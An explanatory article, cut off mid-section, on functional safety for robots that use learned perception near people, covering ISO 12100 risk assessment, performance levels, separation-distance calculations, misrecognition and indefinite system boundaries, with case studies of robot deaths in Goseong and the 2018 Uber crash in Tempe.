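# Functional safety of robots that use AI near people: misrecognition of humans and indefinite system boundaries

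## How robot safety is analysed, and where learned software enters

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control or protection system responding correctly to its inputs. A fence around a robot protects people without such a system, but a laser scanner that halts the robot when somebody crosses a line works only if the scanner detects the crossing, the controller acts on the signal and the motors stop in time. Functional safety covers that whole chain, from the sensor to the brake. Its principles originated in the military, nuclear and aerospace industries before railways, process plants and machine builders adopted them.

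Robot safety analysis assumes that someone can describe the machine and its uses before it runs, and that a dangerous outcome can be traced to a broken part or a design mistake. Robots that work near people increasingly use software that makes both assumptions less reliable. Developers train this software on examples, rather than writing it rule by rule, to find people in camera images or choose the robot's movements. It can overlook a person even when no part of the robot is broken. A robot that takes on new tasks or receives new software after its sale is also hard to describe completely at any one moment.

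### The order of work

Safety analysis for all kinds of machinery starts with ISO 12100, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its 2010 edition, which Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces without changes, gives the designer five tasks in a fixed order: determine the limits of the machine, identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each, judge whether the risk needs reducing, and reduce it. Because the limits come first, if the designer leaves a use or a place outside them, its hazards are not identified, and nobody estimates their risk or designs protection against them.

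Use limits cover the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the designer did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. They also cover everyone who may come near the machine, including trained operators, office staff who know the site's walkways but not the machine, visitors and children. Space limits cover the machine's range of movement and the room that people need to operate or maintain it. Time limits cover the working life of the machine and its parts, and the service intervals. Other limits cover surrounding conditions such as temperature, dust, rain and direct sunlight, which heats motors and can also prevent a robot that relies on a camera from seeing anything.

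A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm. The designer looks for hazards in every phase of the machine's life and in every task, including clearing a jam, finding a fault and restarting after an unplanned stop. The risk of a hazardous situation combines the severity of the possible harm with its probability. That probability depends on how often and how long people are within reach, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether a person could still get out of the way. ISO 12100 cautions that a lack of past accidents is no reason to presume the risk is low, which is especially relevant to new kinds of robot.

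Where the risk is too high, the designer first tries inherently safe design, such as a lighter and slower arm, then safeguards such as fences, light curtains and scanners, and finally warnings and instructions. This order reflects experience. According to the text from Standards Malaysia, even good safeguards can fail and users may ignore instructions, while a property of the machine itself is likely to last. The safety of a slow, light arm also does not depend on recognising people. If these measures do not reduce the risk enough, the designer may go back and set new limits.

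Some safeguards work only if a control system works correctly. ISO 12100 defines a safety function as a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Stopping an arm when a person comes near is a safety function, unlike counting finished parts. For each safety function, the designer writes down what triggers it and which safe state the robot must reach, usually standstill with the power off.

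### The standards that apply to robots

ISO ranks its machinery standards by how general they are. ISO 12100 applies to all machines. Others deal with one aspect of safety or one type of safeguard, and the most specific deal with one group of machines. Where a standard for a group of machines departs from a general one, the specific standard prevails. Four of them matter most for robots near people:

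- ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots (Part 1) and the cells and applications that companies build around them (Part 2). It is the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025), and, as The Robot Report describes, it takes in the rules for collaborative robots that previously stood apart in ISO/TS 15066.
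- ISO 13849 governs how designers build and rate the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions, whether those parts are electronic, mechanical, hydraulic or pneumatic.
- ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which include many of the mobile robots in warehouses.
- ISO 13482:2014 covers personal care robots, and ISO's *Robotics*, a final draft that was in its approval phase in June 2026, will replace it with requirements for service robots in private and commercial use.

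The scope of ISO 13482 matters because service robots touch people as part of their work. BSI, the British standards body, gives close interaction and physical contact as the reason for the standard. The new version excludes industrial and medical robots.

### Rating a safety function

How dependable a safety function must be depends on the risk. ISO 13849 expresses this dependability as a performance level (PL), from a to e. Istec's *What are the differences between Safety Integrity Level (SIL) and Performance Level* sets out a risk graph that designers can use to find the level a function needs. The graph branches on whether the possible injury is minor or severe, whether people are in danger seldom or often, and whether they can get out of the way. Severe injury, frequent danger and little chance of escape lead to PL e, while minor injury, rare danger and a fair chance of escape lead to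 PL a.

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4 instead. The levels on both scales correspond to dangerous failure rates (PFH), the average number of failures per hour that leave the safety function unable to protect.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | Matching SIL |
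|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

SIL 4 has no counterpart among the performance levels. At the highest failure rate allowed for its level, a PL a function fails dangerously about once in fourteen months of continuous running, and a PL d function about once in 114 years. An operator running 1,000 such PL d robots round the clock would still see a dangerous failure about every six weeks, although a failure can injure someone only if a person is in the wrong place.

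Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that the dangerous failure rate of a safety function is the sum of the rates for its sensor, logic and drive. A camera unit at 3 × 10⁻⁷, a controller at 1 × 10⁻⁷ and a drive at 2 × 10⁻⁷ give 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is PL d. With the same controller and drive but a camera unit at 8 × 10⁻⁷, the sum is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and the function drops to PL c.

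Keyence's *PL Parameters* lists four things that determine the performance level a design achieves: its category, the mean time to dangerous failure of its parts, its diagnostic coverage and its protection against common-cause failure.

The category describes the structure. In categories B and 1, a single channel runs from the sensor to the motor, so one fault can disable the function. Category 1 differs from B only in using better-proven components. Category 2 adds a regular test. Categories 3 and 4 have two channels that check each other, so no single fault disables the function, and category 4 also withstands faults that accumulate undetected between tests. The highest achievable performance level (PL) is b for category B, c for category 1, d for category 2 and e for categories 3 and 4.

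Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* classifies a part's mean time to dangerous failure as low at 3 to 10 years, medium at 10 to 30 years and high at 30 to 100 years. It also classifies diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system's own tests detect, as none below 60%, low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%.

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause, such as overheating in a shared cabinet, disables two supposedly independent channels at once. A second channel helps only to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the first. ISO 13849 therefore requires designers to score their precautions against such failures using a checklist and to reach at least 65 points.

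These calculations concern parts that wear out or break. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report, offers designers an alternative calculation using Markov models, in which a system moves at constant rates between states such as "working" and "one channel down". According to a description of the draft from ISO, users must verify that the assumption of constant rates fits their system. It may fit a relay quite well, but it does not obviously fit a person detector, whose errors depend on who stands in front of it and in what light. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report of 2024, addresses whether such a component can carry a safety rating at all.

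### Faults, and designs that fall short

Protection can fail for different reasons, which need different remedies. A random hardware fault is a part failing at an unpredictable time, such as a relay welding shut or a memory cell flipping. Engineers know from large numbers of similar parts how often this happens, and they address it with better parts, self-tests and second channels. A systematic fault is a mistake built into the system, such as a program that reads millimetres as metres. It has no meaningful hourly rate because it occurs whenever the same conditions return. Engineers guard against it with reviews, testing and disciplined development.

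A functional insufficiency is a hazard that arises when every part works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. ISO 21448 addresses these hazards in road vehicles. The standard does not apply to robots, but robot builders can borrow its vocabulary. Some hazard analysis methods, such as STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), also look for unsafe commands that can occur when no part has failed.

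When a robot fails to detect a person, the cause is usually a functional insufficiency. Suppose a worker in grey overalls crouches behind a pallet with only her back visible. The camera takes a sharp picture, the processor computes without error, and the program runs as written, but the detector gives the shape a score too low to count as a person. The robot's self-tests pass, and a technician who inspects it afterwards finds nothing to replace. A second computer running a copy of the same detector on the same picture gives the same low score.

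The terms in ISO 12100 fit this case awkwardly. The standard defines a failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, and a note excludes items that consist only of software. The detector never had the ability to find that worker, so the miss is not a failure under this definition. It is a malfunction, a wider term that means the machine does not perform an intended function, for reasons that include design deficiencies. The miss therefore belongs on the hazard list but is not counted in the failure rate.

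Such a miss differs from an ordinary systematic fault, even though the same picture will produce it every time, because a learned component has no complete specification. A reviewer can check a program that confuses millimetres and metres against its specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that for a learned component, data take the place of the specification. Because nobody can collect data for every possible input, that specification always has gaps. The textbook chapter *Safety* goes further and questions whether engineers can always say what "correct" means for a learned model. Some misses do have conventional causes. If the image sensor is failing, the miss is a hardware fault. If a programmer swapped the red and blue channels of the image before it reached the detector, it is an ordinary systematic fault.

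### How a learned detector arrives at "person"

A camera delivers an image as a grid of numbers. The detector, typically a neural network, processes these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, using coefficients fixed by training. It outputs candidate boxes, each with a position in the image, a label such as "person" or "pallet", and a score between 0 and 1. The software discards every box that scores below a threshold the engineers chose, merges boxes that lie over the same object, and sends the rest to the robot's control system. If the threshold is 0.5 and a person scores 0.48, the control system receives no detection of that person.

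Lowering the threshold makes the robot miss fewer people but stop more often for objects such as coat racks. Needless stops can reduce safety because they slow production, which ISO 12100 lists among the incentives to defeat a protective measure. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that a person is present only if somebody has checked the scores against the facts in the place where the robot works.

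Training requires people to draw a box around each object in a large number of images and label it. An algorithm then adjusts the network until its boxes are close to the ones people drew. The National Academies trace several kinds of error to this procedure. The images may not cover all the conditions in which the machine will work. Training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones, so the network may detect someone crouching or lying down less reliably than someone walking upright. The network may also rely on coincidences. One system that told bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Finally, the people who draw the boxes make mistakes, which the network learns.

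Errors also increase when conditions at the place of use differ from the training data, a mismatch known as distribution shift. This can happen because the data never covered some of the conditions, because the images came from a simulation, or because a case that was rare in training is common on site. An out-of-distribution input, one unlike the training data, may look ordinary to a person. Ideally, a detector would flag such inputs as ones it may not handle reliably. Detecting novelty is also imperfect, because a network learns only the features needed for its training task, and a new object can differ from known ones in features the network did not learn.

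Small changes to an image can matter as much as large ones. *Safety* formally defines a model f as robust if f(x) = f(x′) for every image x and every image x′ whose distance d(x, x′) from it is less than some small ε. No useful model satisfies this everywhere, because it must draw a border between "person" and "not a person", and images close to that border have neighbours on the other side. A slight blur or a drop of rain on the lens can move an image across it. The definition also does not specify which changes should count as small, and deciding this is most of the difficulty in applying it to a robot.

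### How a learned controller moves a robot

A learned controller is control software whose behaviour comes from training rather than from explicitly written rules such as "keep the elbow away from the operator's head". Many times a second, it takes in observations (camera images, joint angles, contact forces, sometimes a written instruction) and outputs the next movement, for example a speed for each joint or a target position for the hand. Some developers train the controller to imitate recordings of people steering the robot. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries out movements, often in simulation, and those that earn a higher numerical reward become more likely.

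Reinforcement learning can find very effective controllers for difficult systems, but the National Academies warn that these controllers may become unstable and crash. In their example of robot grasping, the success rate dropped drastically after changes to the scene or to the shape of the gripper. A failed grasp is mostly a nuisance, but the robot may then move in a way that nobody has seen before.

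Learned detectors and learned controllers enter the safety analysis at different points. A learned controller can remain outside the safety function. In that case, a conventional circuit caps the speed and stops the arm when a scanner trips, regardless of the controller's commands, and the analyst assumes that any movement within those limits may happen. *Safety* notes that engineers can build safe systems out of unreliable components if other mechanisms catch the errors. A learned detector that triggers the stop is inside the safety function. If it misses a person, the circuit receives no signal to stop the arm.

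### The protective separation distance

ISO/TS 15066, whose rules are now part of ISO 10218, describes a way of working without a fence called speed and separation monitoring. The robot may move while people are nearby as long as the gap never falls below a protective separation distance S:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance that the person covers towards the robot while the robot reacts and stops.
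- S_r is the distance that the robot covers during its reaction time, before it begins to brake.
- S_s is the distance that the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, how far a part of the body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the measured position of the person.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the position of the robot.

In one example, a person and a robot move straight toward each other, the person at 1.6 m/s and the robot at 1.0 m/s. The robot needs 0.1 s to react and then 0.3 s to stop. The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m in that time. The robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m while it brakes at constant deceleration. With an intrusion distance of 0.20 m and total uncertainties of 0.10 m, the required separation distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.19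 m, more than half of which comes from the person's walking.

If the detector recognises the person 0.5 s late, the person walks another 0.8 m and the robot, still at full speed, travels another 0.5 m. The required distance therefore grows by 1.3 m to 2.49 m. If the builders had set it at 1.19 m, the person and robot, closing at 2.6 m/s, would meet after about 0.46 s, before the robot had begun to brake.

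A camera that delivers 30 images a second produces 15 in half a second. A detector's misses in those images are not independent, because successive images show the person in nearly the same pose and light, and whatever lowered the score in the first image is probably still there in the fifteenth. If the misses were independent, a detector that misses a person in one image out of a hundred would miss that person in all 15 with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The formula also has no term for a person whom the sensor never reports. Z_d allows for an error of some centimetres in the person's measured position, which applies only if the sensor has detected the person.

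### Misrecognition

Misrecognition is any error by which a robot's perception misses a person, labels the person as something else, or recognises the person too late. A miss, also called a missed detection or false negative, fails to trigger the safety function. A wrong label can be worse than no label if the robot's task involves the object it mistakes the person for, since it may then move towards the person to carry out that task. Late recognition uses up the separation distance, as in the example. Reporting a person where there is none wastes production time but is not misrecognition under this definition.

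Older safety sensors largely avoid misrecognition because they do not classify what they detect. A light curtain responds when an opaque object interrupts its beams, so the machine stops for a carton as well as for an arm. A mobile robot that stopped for every pallet would make little progress through a warehouse, and a robot that hands parts to a worker has to come close to that worker. Builders use learned detectors so that the robot can treat people and things differently, but these detectors can fail to recognise a person.

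### Indefinite system boundary

A machine has an indefinite system boundary when nobody can fully state in advance its limits, or the set of parts and influences to be analysed. The phrase is a description, not a term from any standard. An indefinite boundary complicates the first step of risk assessment under ISO 12100. According to Kjellén and Albrechtsen, the purpose of that step is to get to know the machine and describe the system reasonably for the steps that follow. Uncertainty about the boundary can come from the machine's tasks, its operating conditions, the machines it interacts with, the interfaces between its components, or changes over time, and a single robot may have several of these problems.

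Safety analysis under ISO 12100 depends heavily on the machine's tasks. The standard defines a machine as parts joined together for a specific application, and the designer identifies hazards task by task. A welding robot has a short list of tasks, but the tasks of a robot that accepts instructions in everyday language can't all be listed in advance, so its designer can at best describe the ones somebody has tried.

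Developers write an operational design domain (ODD), a list of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The list may be clear on paper but still hard to apply. In what the National Academies call open worlds, new kinds of objects turn up even inside the domain. A machine that has to check for itself whether it is still inside the domain may also rely on learned perception, which is prone to the errors described above.

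The boundary of a system is harder to define when machines interact. ISO 12100 allows the designer to treat several machines as one when they work as an integral whole. This suits a production line, but fits a fleet of mobile robots under shared traffic software less well. If one robot stands still in an aisle, others can be sent round it along paths where people do not expect them, and an analysis of a single robot would not show this.

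Inside the machine, interfaces between components cause problems even when each component meets its own specification. The camera, detector and arm may come from three different companies. In the example above, the maker of the arm assumed a stop signal would arrive within 0.1 s. If the detector's supplier promised a certain accuracy but no particular speed, the distance is wrong even though neither company made a mistake. ISO 12100 requires the designer to identify where safety functions are not separate from other functions. When one network finds both the parts to grip and the people to avoid, there may be no separation between the two functions.

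The 2010 text is most clearly dated in how it treats change over time. Its time limits concern wear and service intervals, but retraining can alter a robot's behaviour without any physical change. The National Academies regard continuous data collection and retraining as a requirement in open worlds, so a manufacturer that follows this advice will soon be selling a robot that behaves differently from the one it assessed. ISO has so far been cautious about such machines. Its 2021 report on machine learning in machinery, ISO/TR 22100-5, covers learning systems that act within specific limits and excludes those designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, according to the abstract in AI Standards Hub's *Safety of machinery* (2021).

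A revision of ISO 12100 would bring part of this into the main standard. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft from October 2025, expands the use limits to include limits on the use of artificial intelligence, such as the type of training data. It also lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" as a reason for a malfunction and adds a passage on remote software updates. The 2010 edition remains in force until ISO adopts a new one. The German standards institute published a further version for comment, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), dated July. Certifico, an Italian compliance publisher, gives 15 September 2026 as the closing date for voting on the third draft.

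## Goseong, 2023: a death reported as misrecognition

On 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man at a bell pepper sorting centre in Goseong, a county in the south of South Korea. The robot was one of two at the plant that stacked boxes of vegetables on pallets. The man, who was in his forties, worked for a robot company and had come to check a sensor on the machine. According to Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, the gripper crushed him at about 7:45 pm. The arm had pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries. IT World Canada's *Robot crushes technician at produce facility* adds that he was diagnosing a problem with the sensor before a planned test run.

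### Two police accounts, a day apart

The account that spread internationally came from Yonhap, a South Korean news agency, which cited the police. The Guardian's *Industrial robot crushes man to death in South Korean distribution centre* (2023) carried Yonhap's account that the robot appeared to have malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. Asia Business Daily likewise reported that police believed the sensor had recognised the man as a box and the gripper had then tried to lift him.

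A day later the police gave the Associated Press a different account of the accident, reported in Kim's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*. Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the Goseong station, said the robot was a machine that "simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets", not an advanced AI robot. A second officer, who spoke anonymously, said security video showed the man near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the arm. He said the robot had clearly not confused a human with a box. The police thought human error was more likely than a fault in the machine, but they were still looking for defects.

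The later account is better supported because it draws on video and on a named investigator's description of the machine. But he was speaking two days into the investigation, and he called his explanation only likely. The video can show what the man was carrying but not which signal started the arm. The press reports do not give the robot's model, the type of sensor or the program it was running.

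The police told Asia Business Daily that they would question the plant's safety staff and check for negligence. A search of Korean sources nearly three years later found no published outcome, charge or trial. Newspapers do report the outcomes of some similar cases. Asia Business Daily's *Maeil Dairies Cleared of Serious Accident Charges* reports that prosecutors in Pyeongtaek dropped a case against the dairy company's chief executive over a worker's death at a conveyor, which they attributed to the worker's negligence. This is probably the death at a Pyeongtaek milk factory that Kim lists among earlier robot accidents. A decision not to prosecute doesn't establish whether a different machine would have kept the worker alive.

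### Wrong recognition and no recognition

A robot can treat a person as a box for two reasons. Its software may sort detected objects into categories and put the person in the wrong one, or the robot may have no category for people and act on any object its sensor detects.

Misrecognition requires a classifier, which in this case gives "box" the highest score. Engineers can try to reduce such errors with more varied training images, a different threshold or a second type of sensor.

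Many palletising machines have no classifier. A light beam crosses the conveyor at the pick-up point, and when something blocks it, the sensor's output changes from 0 to 1 and the program starts the arm. The programmer treats the 1 as "a box is ready", which is safe only if nothing but boxes can reach the beam. A sleeve or a head produces the same 1, and in that case the sensor has worked correctly and there is no model to retrain.

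This has killed people elsewhere. *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), from Western Australia's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a machine operator at a fertiliser factory who accidentally activated a light sensor. The arm of a robot palletiser moved and trapped him against the steel rollers of the pick-up station. Nobody seems to have attributed his death to misrecognition.

At Goseong there are at least three possibilities:

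- Camera software labelled the man's body as a box. This would be wrong recognition, and a better classifier might have helped.
- A simple sensor responded to his body. This would be no recognition.
- The sensor, simple or not, responded to the box in his hands. Its output would then have been right, because there really was a box, and even a perfect box detector would have started the arm.

The anonymous officer's account matches the last of these. Kang's description of the machine fits a simple sensor, though it doesn't rule out some conventional image processing. The statement in early reports that the robot "failed to differentiate" the man from the boxes doesn't help to choose between the three, since it is true of all of them. Global News' *Robotic arm crushes man to death in South Korean vegetable packing factory* (2023) combines the two police accounts, explaining that the machine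 was too unsophisticated to tell an employee from a box.

If the police were right about the machine, the death does not count as misrecognition in the sense used here, because a system that was not designed to detect people makes no recognition error when it fails to detect one. By contrast, in a 2018 death in Tempe, Arizona, learned software was designed to detect people but kept reclassifying the pedestrian. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, nevertheless lists Goseong as incident 599 and reproduces The Guardian's article. Anyone who counts its entries to estimate how often robots misrecognise people should check what sort of sensor each robot had.

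### Maintenance belongs inside the limits of the machine

Whatever the sensor was, a man was within reach of an arm that could start by itself. Manufacturers of traditional industrial robots rely mainly on separation to prevent this, using cages and cells to keep the robots apart from workers (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019, *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*). But a cage protects only the people outside it, and a technician checking a sensor on the arm has to go inside.

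The limits that a designer sets under ISO 12100 should therefore include testing, fault-finding and maintenance. If they cover only "stacks boxes behind a closed fence", they omit the work during which the fence no longer protects people.

There is little excuse for leaving out maintenance and repair. *중대재해처벌법에 대한 이해②* (이, 2021), an explanation of South Korea's law on serious accidents, reports that 201 workers died from 2018 to 2020 after being caught in machinery in manufacturing workplaces, 132 of them during maintenance or repair. In 2020 alone, it was 48 out of 60. These figures cover all machines, not just robots. But people presumably spend far fewer hours repairing machines than running them, so the risk per hour must be much higher during repair. For robots specifically, Asia Business Daily reports 355 casualties in South Korea from 2011 to 2020, including 29 deaths. In 187 of the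 355 cases, the machine caught or pinched the person. Kim also mentions a robot at a car parts factory in Gunsan that seriously injured a worker in March 2023, when that worker was also examining the machine.

The boundary of the Goseong system was therefore not indefinite. Someone could have listed "technician checks the box sensor" years in advance.

It also makes "human error" a rather unhelpful verdict. Nobody has reported why the man was carrying a box, but holding one up is the obvious way to check a sensor that detects boxes. If that is what he was doing, his only mistake was doing it while the arm was live, which the designer and the plant could have prevented in several ways.

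### The measures meant for this work

The most reliable measure is for the technician to switch off the supply to the motors, lock the switch and keep the key, so that neither a sensor nor a colleague can start the machine. *가동중인 벨트컨베이어 점검중 협착*, a Korean case study of a man who died in 2006 after a running conveyor caught his arm during an inspection, recommends stopping the machine and then either locking the starter and keeping the key separately or putting up a sign, which is clearly the weaker choice. If the sensor has its own low-voltage supply, the technician can still check it with the motors isolated, by holding a box in front of it and watching the signal change while the robot arm stays unpowered.

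Some tests need the arm to move. For these, ISO 12100 requires a special control mode that meets four conditions at once. The mode must disable all other modes, let dangerous parts move only while someone keeps a control pressed, such as an enabling device, and allow movement only under reduced risk, for instance at low speed. The fourth condition, which is directly relevant to Goseong, is that the mode must prevent the machine's own sensors from setting off a dangerous movement, whether a person activates them on purpose or by accident.

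An enabling device is a hand-held switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if a frightened person either lets go or clenches their hand. ISO 10218 limits the robot's speed during this kind of manual work to 250 millimetres per second.

The speed matters because it strongly affects how far the gripper travels before it stops. Suppose the gripper normally moves at 2 m/s, the control system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then takes 0.5 s to brake. The gripper travels 0.2 m before braking and 0.5 m during it. If a person first needs half a second to notice the movement and release the switch, that adds another metre, for a total of 1.7 m. At 0.25 m/s, with the same reaction times and braking force, the total is about 0.16 m. The arm may still hurt someone at that speed, but the person has a fair chance of stopping it or stepping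 back.

Very little of this appears in the published accounts of the accident.

| Measure | What the public record shows for Goseong |
|---|---|
| Fence with a gate switch | Unknown. |
| Isolation of energy | Not in effect, since the arm moved and gripped. Whether the plant had locks or a procedure is unknown. |
| Special control mode | Unknown. A start triggered by the box sensor would point to automatic operation, or to a test of it. |
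| Enabling device | Unknown. A man with a box in his hands could hardly have been holding one, though a colleague might have. |
| Reduced speed | Unknown. |
| Sensor prevented from starting the arm | Absent, if the anonymous officer's explanation is right. |

WorkSafe WA gave a much fuller account of the fertiliser factory. Someone had added an unguarded gate to the fence after the robot went into service, and a gap allowed people to squeeze through without activating a safety device. The operator went in while the robot still had power. No comparable account of the Goseong site has been published, so we can't assume the same failings there. Global News reports that the company that owns the plant called for safer systems for testing and introducing robots, which suggests that it saw the testing as part of the problem.

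### Would person recognition have saved him?

Even a robot able to recognise people might not have stopped if its detector was pointed elsewhere, responded too late or had been switched off.

The detector would have had to find a man at very close range, with a box covering part of his body, and possibly leaning over the conveyor. A sensor aimed at the pick-up point would have detected only part of him. Other parts of a robot besides the gripper are also dangerous. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from the US occupational safety institute, describes how the back end of a robot pinned a die-casting operator against a steel safety pole. A camera aimed at the gripper could well have missed him, so the detector has to cover everywhere the arm can reach.

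The protective separation distance formula gives roughly 2 m for the assumed arm, if a person may walk towards it at 1.6 m/s and the intrusion distance and uncertainties come to 0.3 m. A technician at the pick-up point stands where the gripper comes down in every cycle, so the detector would have had to keep the arm away from him for as long as he stood there, rather than let it approach and then stop it.

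Whether such a detector would have prevented the death depends on the robot's operating mode. In automatic mode, it probably would have, provided it recognised him, and so would a laser scanner that stops the arm for any object in the area. If the motors had been isolated, they could not have driven the arm, so no detector would have been needed. In the special control mode, the enabling device and low speed would have protected him, and the box sensor could not have started the arm.

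It is hard to protect a technician who wants to stand beside the robot and watch it complete a normal cycle. A working person detector would stop the robot, so he would have to switch the detector off or go outside, as with a fence. The technician in Goseong had come because of a problem with a sensor. If the builders had used one camera to find both boxes and people, he might have been relying for protection on the same camera he was there to check.

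A later death in the same county makes a stronger case for detecting people. In September 2026, two workers entered the area of a palletising robot at Ottogi SF, a food factory, to check a fault. NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) reports the company's account that one of them came out, thought the other had left too, and pressed the reset button. The arm trapped the second man against a pallet, and he died four days later. According to 서울신문's *[속보] 로봇에 압착된 40대 작업자 끝내 숨져… 식품 제조공장서 점검 중 사고* (2026), he had gone underneath the robot to inspect it.

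In this case a colleague was mistaken about where the man was, and a detector that blocked the reset while anyone remained inside could have caught the mistake. A scanner that reacts to every object might not work here, because a palletising area is often full of goods. Software that tells people from boxes would be useful, though it would still have to detect a man under the robot's arm. Locking the power switch and keeping the key in his own pocket would also have stopped the restart. 최 (2026), in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*, reports that the labour ministry found no such locking or tagging at the site, and that the dead man's regular job was driving a forklift.

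## Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that a division of the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The car was supposed to recognise people, unlike the Goseong palletiser, at least as the police described that machine.

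A self-driving car is a mobile robot. The robot standards don't cover it, and it moves much faster than anything in a warehouse, but its software, like a warehouse robot's, finds objects, labels them, predicts where they will go and plans a path around them. The Tempe crash has a full public record of those steps. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs them to a tenth of a second. The labels and predicted paths come from Uber's own data. Investigators could check Uber's data on the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders, and the two matched.

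### The last six seconds

The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combined their data and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. The NTSB timeline shows how the software classified Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
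| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
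| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, so it did not slow down for her. The car slowed slightly only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer round her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so this would have taken the car into the space she was about to enter.

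At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer round Herzberg, and the software registered an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, for reasons described below. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, which may not have begun before the operator turned the wheel at 0.02 seconds. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

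### How a new label erased her movement

To predict where an object is going, a computer needs the object's earlier positions as well as its current one. If a person is 8 m to the left of the car's path, and half a second later 7.3 m to the left, she is approaching at 1.4 m/s and will reach the path in a little over five seconds. Engineers call the stored positions the tracking history.

Uber's software combined this history with a goal based on the object's label. It normally gave an object labeled "vehicle" in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

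Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's history. It then treated Herzberg as a new object with one known position, and usually as stationary. If the label lasted long enough for the software to get a second position, it applied the goal and predicted that she would travel along the lane, until the label changed again. She was crossing the road the whole time, which neither prediction reflected.

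Keeping the object's history would not have been enough alone. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the label "vehicle" had lasted 0.3 seconds, and the software used that short history but still predicted travel along the lane. A walking person moves about 40 cm in 0.3 seconds, which is weak evidence against the rule that vehicles follow their lane. A steady "pedestrian" label could have worked, because the software could then predict a crossing from the pedestrian's measured speed.

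The system detected her by radar at about 350 feet (107 m), and the software tracked something at her position until the crash. But it failed to recognise her, since it never labelled her a pedestrian, and largely for that reason it also failed to predict her path. This failure was a misrecognition by wrong label and a functional insufficiency.

The reason the labels kept changing is less clear. The NTSB says little about it except that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. The label "bicycle" was partly right, because she was pushing one. The investigators write that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was not near a crosswalk, but elsewhere in the report they say it could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and just didn't assign them the goal of crossing. The second account fits the rest of the description better.

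### People who cross away from a crosswalk

Uber had specified the conditions in which the car could drive itself, known as its operational design domain. The car had to stay on mapped routes, off highways and at or below 45 mph. It could drive in the dark, but not in heavy rain or snow. The car was within this domain when it hit Herzberg.

The list described roads and weather, but not what people on those roads might do. The prediction software assigned an explicit goal only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. It could operate on N. Mill Avenue at night, but it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing that road away from a crosswalk.

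Uber knew that people jaywalked. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which simulated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. The test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The road's central strip had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs directed people to use a crosswalk. The nearest one was 380 feet (116 m) away.

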